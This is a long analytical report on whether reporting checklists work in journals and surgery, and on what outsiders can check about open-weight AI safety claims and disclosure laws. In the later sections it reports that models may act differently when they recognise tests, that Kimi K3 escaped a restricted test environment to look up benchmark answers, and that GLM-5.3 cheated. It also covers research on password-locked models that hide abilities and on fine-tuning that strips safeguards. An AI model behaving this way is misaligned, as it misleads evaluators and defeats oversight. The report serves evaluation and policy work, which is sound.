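The largest trial took place at *PLOS ONE*, an online journal that published about 5,000 papers a year on live animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. In the checklist group, the journal emailed authors that their paper could not advance without the checklist, and asked them to give the page where they had addressed each item. In practice, the journal asked twice and then let the paper advance anyway. Nobody compared the checklists with the papers. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know a trial was under way.

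The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. Two trained reviewers, who did not know which group a paper was in, scored each one on about 100 questions covering 38 parts of ARRIVE. A third reviewer settled disagreements. No paper in either group complied fully. Because none of the 332 papers in the checklist group did, the true rate of full compliance after such a request is probably no more than about 1%.

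Full compliance is a strict standard. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 38 independent requirements would meet all of them only 14% of the time (0.95³⁸). But the median paper was far from full compliance, meeting 39.5% of the relevant requirements in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group.

Only one requirement showed a clear improvement. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions rose from 52% to 74%, a gain of 22 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 15 to 29 points. Authors can look up and add such details, like the lighting schedule and type of food, after an experiment. In both groups, 19% of papers reported blinded assessment, which matters far more for bias. The share of papers that explained the number of animals rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but the trial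 was not designed to detect such small changes.

Authors returned completed checklists for 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group. A journal that measured compliance by counting checklists would have recorded a rate of 91%, although none of the papers complied fully. The requests also increased the median time papers spent in the journal's office to nine days, compared with six for the other group.

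A more convenient checklist did little better. CONSORT has separate extensions for special kinds of trial, such as those that randomise whole clinics, so authors may have to combine several lists. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) built a website that merged the lists and tested it in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*. Editors at 46 journals asked authors who were revising a trial report to use the site. It randomly gave them either a customised checklist to complete and send to the editor, or only a tool for drawing a diagram of patient numbers.

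Assessors scored the revised papers on ten important but often neglected CONSORT items, plus five for each relevant extension. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of the items and those without it reported 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% CI −2 to 10). The researchers had hoped for a difference of 15 points, well above that interval. They do not know why authors left recommended items out. They had also planned to count how many authors sent the checklist to the editor, but found this too difficult.

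Hopewell and colleagues excluded 127 of the 324 manuscripts randomised in their trial, mainly because they were not reports of randomised trials, even though editors had clear instructions to include only those. Authors chose the wrong extensions for nearly a quarter of the remaining manuscripts.

In both trials, authors received the request after they had written the paper. Guidance during the writing looked more promising in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, a trial in which master's and doctoral students wrote up studies from published protocols. Sections written with a tool based on CONSORT scored 2.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. However, the students wrote in a dedicated four-hour session with the full study plan in front of them.

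Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a similar idea under ordinary conditions. They randomised 130 lead authors starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word template with the relevant checklist items built in, and half a recommendation of which checklist to use. Only 37 authors sent in a finished manuscript. Template users fully reported 57% of the items and the others 50%, a difference of 7 points (95% CI −5 to 18). With so many dropouts, the trial neither confirms nor rules out a useful effect.

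### Having someone read the paper

The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* has hosted several trials of extra reviewers. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports one that separately tested adding a statistician to the usual reviewers and suggesting that clinical reviewers use checklists such as CONSORT. Adding a statistician improved papers, but suggesting checklists had no apparent benefit.

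In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues took 92 papers that the journal considered suitable for publication and randomly assigned 51 to an additional review. A senior statistician checked each of the 51 against the relevant checklist and listed what was missing, making an average of 13 or 14 requests per paper. Three junior statisticians then rated the final version of every paper from 1 to 5 without knowing its group.

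Papers with the additional review improved by 0.25 points more than the others (95% CI −0.05 to 0.54). Ratings rose for 43% of papers with the additional review, compared with 20% of the others. Four papers in the comparison group received the additional review by mistake. Grouping papers by the reviews they actually received raises the effect to 0.33 points, with an interval entirely above zero (0.03 to 0.63), but loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

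Authors followed the statistician's requests less closely than the ordinary reviewers' requests. Cobo and colleagues think the statistician's requests came too late. For example, a team that did not record why patients dropped out cannot report the reasons when revising the paper.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two *Medicina Clínica* studies covering 152 papers and finds no clear effect of checklists on quality. The analysis combines results from suggesting that reviewers use a checklist with results from a statistician's item-by-item review, so it cannot show whether the second works better than the first.

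The smallest trial showed the clearest gain. *BMJ Open* already required a completed CONSORT checklist with every trial report. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts that had one. For 12 of them, a PhD student with expertise in CONSORT checked eight core items, using the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages. He then listed exactly what was missing, with examples of good wording, and the editor sent the list to the authors with the peer reviews. The other 12 manuscripts had only the usual peer review.

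Before review, the 24 papers adequately reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items, even though every paper came with a completed checklist. After revision, the average was 7.0 for the checked papers and 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for starting scores, the checked papers adequately reported 1.43 more items than the others (95% CI 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine of the checked papers, and six of those adequately reported all eight items. Only one paper in the other group did so, and it had already reported all eight before review.

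The journal rejected three papers from each group before revision, so these papers had no final score. Blanco and colleagues gave each one a score of eight minus its starting score, because they considered rejecting a badly reported paper a success. This is an odd convention, but leaving those papers out gives a larger gain of 1.75 items. The gain disappears only under the extreme assumption that the rejected papers would not have improved at all in the checked group and would have become perfect in the other.

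### The mandatory checklist at Nature journals

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals began requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist when revising a paper. Authors had to state whether they had used randomisation and blinding, how they had chosen the sample size, whether they had excluded any animals or samples, and where in the paper this information appeared. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers submitted before and after the change, and also compares them with papers on similar topics from other publishers. A colleague removed dates and authors' names from the papers before assessors scored them.

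Among animal studies in Nature journals, the number that reported all four items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%), with a 95% interval for the increase of 11 to 22 percentage points. In the other journals, 1 of 164 did so before and 1 of 189 after. Reporting of single items improved much more. The share of animal studies with any statement about blinding rose from about 6% to 63% in Nature journals, but reached only 5% in the other journals.

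These gains are far larger than those at *PLOS ONE*. Hair and colleagues point out that the Nature checklist was part of an organisation-wide effort in which editors were substantially involved, whereas nobody at *PLOS ONE* checked what authors had filled in. Authors revising a paper for a Nature journal probably also had more to lose by ignoring the request.

The Nature study was not randomised, however. Editors and reviewers may have started paying more attention to reporting for other reasons, and most reporting was already improving slowly in both sets of journals. The researchers also never saw the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether editors had let incomplete ones through. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, a comparison of *Nature* with the journal *Cell*, also linked the checklist to better reporting, but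 it was not randomised either.

### Requested items and checked items

The four randomised trials in the table measured the share of items that papers reported, so their results can go on one scale. Cobo and colleagues' 2011 trial rated overall quality, so its results can't go on that scale.

| Intervention | Papers scored | Gain in items reported, in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an ARRIVE checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | 3 (difference between medians, no interval given) |
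| Request for a customised CONSORT checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Writing template (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Expert check of eight items (Blanco and colleagues) | 24, six with assumed scores | 18 (4 to 32) |

These results suggest that asking authors for a checklist has little effect and that having someone check the paper against it has more. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because the 14-point gap between the expert check and the customised checklist has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 29 and could be due to chance.

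Other differences between the trials could also explain the gap. The *BMJ Open* checker asked for the same eight items that the assessors later scored, while authors at *PLOS ONE* were given the whole ARRIVE checklist. A short list may be easier to satisfy whether or not anyone checks it, and both Hair and colleagues and the WebCONSORT team recommend concentrating on fewer items. The checker also told authors exactly what to add and showed them how to word it, which may have mattered more than the checking itself. He was a single specialist working on 12 papers, and an employee who had to check hundreds might be less thorough.

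None of these trials isolated the effect of a journal's power to refuse a paper. The PhD student and the statistician could only make requests, although authors presumably realised that ignoring them might annoy the editor. Blanco and colleagues argue that such checks should not generally decide whether a journal publishes a paper. A better test would be to send two groups of authors the same expert list of omissions and tell only one group that the journal would hold their paper until they had addressed the omissions. For now, the best evidence for refusal is the rise in trial registration after journals began turning away unregistered trials.

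Checking also takes a lot of staff time. The *BMJ Open* check took an average of 87 minutes per paper for eight items. At that rate, checking the roughly 5,000 animal papers that *PLOS ONE* published each year would take about 7,250 hours, or around four full-time employees. The checkers may not need to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers using a CONSORT-based tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process, though the study did not test whether papers then improved.

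Software could cut the cost further. The Nature study team reported that simple text searches could detect some measures against bias with over 80% accuracy, both in papers that reported the measure and in papers that did not. If a program with 80% accuracy in both groups screened 100 papers, 60 of which did not mention blinding, it would miss 12 of the 60 omissions and wrongly flag 8 of the other 40 papers. Current language models can probably do much better, but none of these trials tested automated checking.

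The wording of an item limits how well anyone can check it. Reviewers in the *PLOS ONE* trial nearly always agreed on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. Authors could reasonably object if a journal rejected their paper over an item like that. Before a platform blocks a model over an item in an AI safety disclosure, several people need to score real release documents on that item to see whether they agree.

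### Better reporting and better research

Most of these experiments measured reporting, which can improve without any change in the research. In the Nature study, authors most often satisfied the checklist by stating that they had not taken a measure. After the policy change, 23% of animal studies in Nature journals reported using blinding and about 40% reported not using it, while 15% reported a sample size calculation and about 49% reported not doing one.

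Reported use of blinding rose from 4% before the change to 23% after it. This may not mean that experiments improved, because authors filled in the checklist during revision, when most of the work was over. Some had probably already used blinding without reporting it. Researchers would have to follow the same laboratories over several years to find out whether the checklist changed later experiments.

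Reporting that a measure was missing is still useful. Readers who know that a study had no blinding can give its result less weight, but they have to guess if the paper does not mention blinding. A developer's statement that it ran no tampering evaluation is useful in the same way. But if a regulator counted that statement as a completed item, the compliance rate could reach 100% without any developer running the evaluation. The regulator would also need to publish how many developers ran it.

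Scores based on a reporting checklist can mislead for the same reason, yet *Beyond depression and anxiety* used the ARRIVE list to assess the quality of studies, scoring each out of 21.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgical checklists set out actions to take rather than facts to report. Teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges used. Researchers can judge this checklist by patient outcomes.

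*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the first results for the surgical checklist, from eight hospitals in eight countries studied before and after they introduced it. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Ontario required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist and report how often they did so, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

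One explanation is that a nurse can tick all the boxes while the surgeon prepares to cut, so the hospital can truthfully report a completed checklist even though the team never paused. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered and had local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas many Ontario hospitals adopted it because they were required to.

Other explanations are possible. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the eight hospitals, four of which were in lower-income countries, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. Three months may also have been too short for surgical teams to change their habits. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit that the study could not detect. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals and may have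 overstated the gain.

The hospitals' reports of near-total checklist use do not show whether teams stopped and went through each item during operations. Observers in a sample of operating theatres could have recorded this.

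## What outsiders can verify from released weights

Outsiders can check a developer's report of a safety test on an open-weight model because the published weights don't change after release. Anyone with the hardware can download them and run the test again. Repeating a drug trial is harder, since it requires recruiting new patients and waiting months or years.

Released weights contain the finished model but not a record of how the developer made it. Many safety claims are about that process, and outsiders can do little to check them from the weights alone.

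### Three groups of safety claims

| Group | Examples | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable from the weights | A test score, a refusal rate, how much further training the safeguards withstand | The weights, the test and enough hardware |
| Checkable only with the developer's records | Which data the developer removed, when it ran a test, who approved the release | Data logs, dated test files, minutes of meetings |
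| Not checkable at present | No modification could make the model dangerous | A method that nobody has yet |

Outsiders can check a test score from the weights only if the developer also publishes the questions, the settings and the scoring rules. Refusal rates are easier to check, since an outsider can send the model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals. However, two teams may disagree about whether a vague, half-helpful answer is a refusal.

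Outsiders can't check a score that a developer got on a private test, even if they have the model's weights. The developer may have good reasons to keep the test private, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and some questions about weapons would help an attacker. But if an outsider gets a different score on another test, that doesn't show the developer's score is wrong.

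Outsiders can test the consequences of a claim about training, but not the claim itself. Suppose a developer reports that it removed all detailed virology from the training data. If the model answers advanced virology questions, the filter missed something. If it can't, the filter may have worked, or the developer may have suppressed the knowledge late in training, in which case further training could bring it back.

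No test can establish that a model is safe under every possible modification. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only truthfully claim that tampering takes substantial resources. Developers have trouble ruling out danger even with full access to their own models. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

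Outside tests are better at refuting safety claims than at confirming them. One team can disprove a claim that a model is safe by getting dangerous help from it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because the team may have lacked skill, money or time.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the best-known attempt by a developer to measure what malicious users could do with its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. Before release, OpenAI trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the results with its closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

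The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. But on questions about practical lab know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to Zhang, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance the frontier, and it published the weights.

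Outsiders can repeat much of OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss. They can download gpt-oss and the rival open models, train their own modified version and run whichever tests are public. Their version might score higher than OpenAI's, which would show that OpenAI underestimated the worst case. They can't check from the weights whether OpenAI tried as hard as it reported, or whether it would have withheld the model after a worse result.

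The comparison is also out of date, because it measured marginal risk against models from mid-2025, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since. A developer releasing a model now would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

### Filtered data and durable safeguards

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing dangerous material before training gives more lasting protection than teaching a finished model to refuse. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents related to biological threats filtered out. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards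 could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

The filtered models in this experiment could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but Casper and colleagues note that it also discarded many harmless documents.

The team published both filtered and unfiltered models, so an outsider can measure the effect of filtering without relying on the team's own scores. This is rarely possible with a commercial release.

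Later evidence suggests that the effect of filtering training data depends on the subject. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They consider hacking an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

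Whether a safeguard appears durable also depends heavily on how the developer tests it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined published safeguards whose inventors had reported that they survived hostile fine-tuning. Small changes to the test could reverse the finding, in some cases just shuffling the training examples differently or changing the format of the questions. The inventors' results were real but held only under a narrow set of conditions, which attackers have no reason to follow.

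The claim that "the safeguards resist fine-tuning" is too vague to check. An outsider could check a statement that refusals stayed above 90% after a specified amount of training, on specified data, across 20 random orderings. Even that statement would not show which attackers the safeguards might stop. A safeguard that stops a lone amateur for a weekend may delay a well-funded group by no more than a day. Zhang proposes that developers state before testing what they assume about the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

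### What Moonshot reported about Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and paid interface on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. The company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

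*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the testing. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of the removals with a private test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the same test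 of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

| Moonshot's claim | What an outsider needs, besides the K3.1 Pro weights |
|---|---|
| The released model solves 81.0% of the tasks | The tasks, hints and scoring rules |
| A version without the removals solves 90.5% | The same, plus the unreleased version |
| Kimi K3 solves 33.3% | The tasks, hints and scoring rules, plus K3's public weights |
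| Moonshot removed security material from two stages of training | Training records |
| The model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months | Access to those models with their safeguards off |

The main claim, that the removals lowered the score by 9.5 points, is one of the hardest to check because outsiders would need the more dangerous version to make the comparison. Moonshot has a good reason not to publish that version, but it could let a government institute test both privately.

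All four scores also seem to come from a very small test, since they match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives the number of tasks, and a multiple such as 42 would fit too. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals. Two equally capable models, each with a six-in-seven chance of solving any task, would differ by at least two tasks about half the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes such a gap somewhat less likely, but the evidence that the removals had any effect would still be weak. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

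That rise also matters more to anyone worried about misuse. By Moonshot's own figures, the model it released is far better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor, though slightly worse than an open model already available from DeepSeek. Outsiders could check both comparisons with a reasonable public test, since all three models are open.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models is harder because closed-model developers screen requests. An ordinary tester who asks for a working exploit may measure the screening instead of the model's ability. Government evaluators sometimes get access with the safeguards off, so they can better check Moonshot's claim about the frontier.

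Moonshot doesn't seem to have reported how easily someone could restore the missing skills, but outsiders could study this with the weights alone. The skills may be easier to restore than in O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with more training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept much of what K3 knew about security. It is also about 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and its remaining ability is already high.

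News coverage from the month after the weights were released mentions no outside attempt to repeat Moonshot's hacking test or measure how durable the removals are. Someone may have done either without press coverage, and a month is a short time to organise tests on a model this large.

### Outside tests of earlier models

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measure how far a model can get from a known flaw to a working attack.

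Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. An older open-weight model from Z.AI, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. According to TechInformed, K3 did not manage to run code of its choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

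These results show why a score means little unless readers know how the test works. K3 scored about a third on both Moonshot's test and the government test, ExploitBench, but the two scores measure different things. Moonshot's test gives credit only for running the attacker's code, which K3 did in a third of the tasks. ExploitBench gives partial credit, and K3 ran the attacker's code in none of its tasks. Those tasks all concern the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and they may be harder. Someone who saw only the zero would think K3 far less dangerous than someone who saw only Moonshot's figure would.

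The agencies called their assessment preliminary. Because of how they had to access K3, they ran only some of their usual evaluations. NIST reports a wider margin of error for K3's overall cyber ability than for other models' because it based the estimate on ExploitBench alone. Even a result of zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The test also couldn't show why the score was low. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as an American official has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about attacks. This explanation is plausible, but only Moonshot's training records could confirm it.

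Private groups also test open models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 was catching up on some long hacking tasks, although the best closed models were more reliable on the hardest ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines results from several tests into an index for the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model in the index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Adding K3.1 Pro to the index would be a fairly direct check on Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier.

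### Too late, too expensive or too easy to recognise

A check that begins after the weights are public can't affect their release, but it can show whether the developer's next report deserves trust. Staged release allows some time for earlier checks. The British and American agencies published their assessment of K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's service for 12 days before anyone could download it. In that time, an outside team could have measured refusals and hacking ability. A tampering evaluation generally needs the weights or special access from the developer, so the team couldn't have run one, and 12 days would have been very little time even with that access.

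The cost of hardware limits who can check released weights. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This reduces the computation for each word, but the hardware still has to hold all the parameters. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights of K3, which has the same number of parameters, take up 1.5 terabytes. Just storing them would take 19 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning needs considerably more memory than running a model.

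Testers can avoid some of this cost by using companies that host open models and charge by the word. A university group could then measure a refusal rate or repeat a multiple-choice test without owning the hardware, though it would have to trust that the host was running the original version. Tests of durability cost the most because the team has to train the model as well as run it. For the largest models, fewer outsiders can therefore check claims about durability than any other claims, even though durability matters most for misuse.

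A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. An outsider who reruns the developer's test would then get the same misleading result. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests only when they look like test questions, both the developer and the outsider will record a high refusal rate.

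Outsiders can check for hidden abilities in any open-weight model they can afford to train. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover the ability in full. However, the researchers had taught these models to hide the ability, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to expose.

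Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, K3 got out of a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found a similar problem with GLM-5.3. Two teams can therefore run the same model on the same questions and get different scores because only one blocked internet access or threw out the copied answers. On a financial test, Moonshot gave rival models zero for runs in which they had looked up the answers. An outsider needs to know such rules to reproduce a score, and needs the full logs of the original runs to check whether the developer applied them evenly.

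## What current laws require of open-weight developers

Outsiders can't recover training records or test logs from a model's weights, so they see these records only if the developer shares them voluntarily or a law requires it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to disclose safety information around the time of release. The laws differ in which developers they cover, what those developers must disclose, the deadlines, who receives the information, and the penalties for violations.

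All four laws can apply to open-weight models, though many well-known ones probably fall below the thresholds. The most detailed information that European law requires goes to officials, not the public.

### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce it according to the guidelines.

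According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Models trained with that much computation typically have about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, which the Commission defines as "first availability on the Union market, whether via APIs, downloads, cloud services" or other means. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download is therefore covered, even if it has no office in Europe.

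A provider normally has five duties:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The open-source exemption removes the first three requirements. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, architecture and usage information, release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and not monetise it. Some open-weight models may not qualify, for example because their licences require large companies to pay.

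The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by saying that openness itself provides transparency. This is a weak reason for dropping the technical documentation, because it covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy use, which outsiders can't determine from the weights. The exemption does spare a university group some paperwork, most of which the AI Office would probably never ask to see.

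The exemption also leaves the public without a safety disclosure. The provider of an exempt model must publish a summary of its training content but does not have to report which dangers it tested for.

People who modify someone else's model usually have no duties. They become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then they only have to document the changes. Removing the refusals from a large model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

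### When an open model loses the exemption

A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

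Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whether or not the provider publishes the weights.

Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

### The Code of Practice

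The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. By September 2026 the signatories included OpenAI, Google, Mistral, IBM and Microsoft, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company assesses and manages risk in general. It defines measurable levels of capability and states which safeguards the company would need at each level. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before a release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

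In the model report, which covers a particular model, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, it must describe how it ran and scored the test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These rules would make it harder to leave out an unfavourable test, an omission that readers of an ordinary technical report can't detect.

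Several of the Code's provisions address tampering. A company's safeguards must be able to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how it plans to distribute the model. Its report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model's abilities are drawn out as fully as possible. When assessing risk, companies must generally consider versions of the model with few or no safeguards as well as the official one. The Code also lists staged release as a possible safeguard, including withholding the weights at first.

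The deadline fits open releases less well. A company normally gives the AI Office its model report by the day of release, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must submit an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release. The interim report doesn't have to include evaluation results, so a company could publish weights about three weeks before officials see those results. Officials could still demand changes to a hosted model at that point.

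The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of the model report if the model meets the Code's criteria for being about as safe as an existing reference model, or safer.

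### European powers and fines

The Commission gave providers a year to adjust and has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

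A recall would have little effect on an open-weight model that many people had already downloaded.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, was the model for two later laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Both apply from January 2027, although some of SB 315's main duties begin a year later. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

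All three laws cover "frontier developers", people or companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Under California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or for building into other programs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define deployment in almost the same words. Publishing weights clearly meets this definition, since downloaders use, copy and modify the model. None of the three laws exempts open-source models.

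A developer doesn't deploy a model by giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it, so testers can examine the model before the developer owes a public report. Illinois also makes an exception for access given mainly for research. A developer might argue that this exception covers weights published under a research-only licence, though that would be hard to defend if anyone could download them.

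All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their website by the time they deploy a model. The report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The laws define catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or loss of control.

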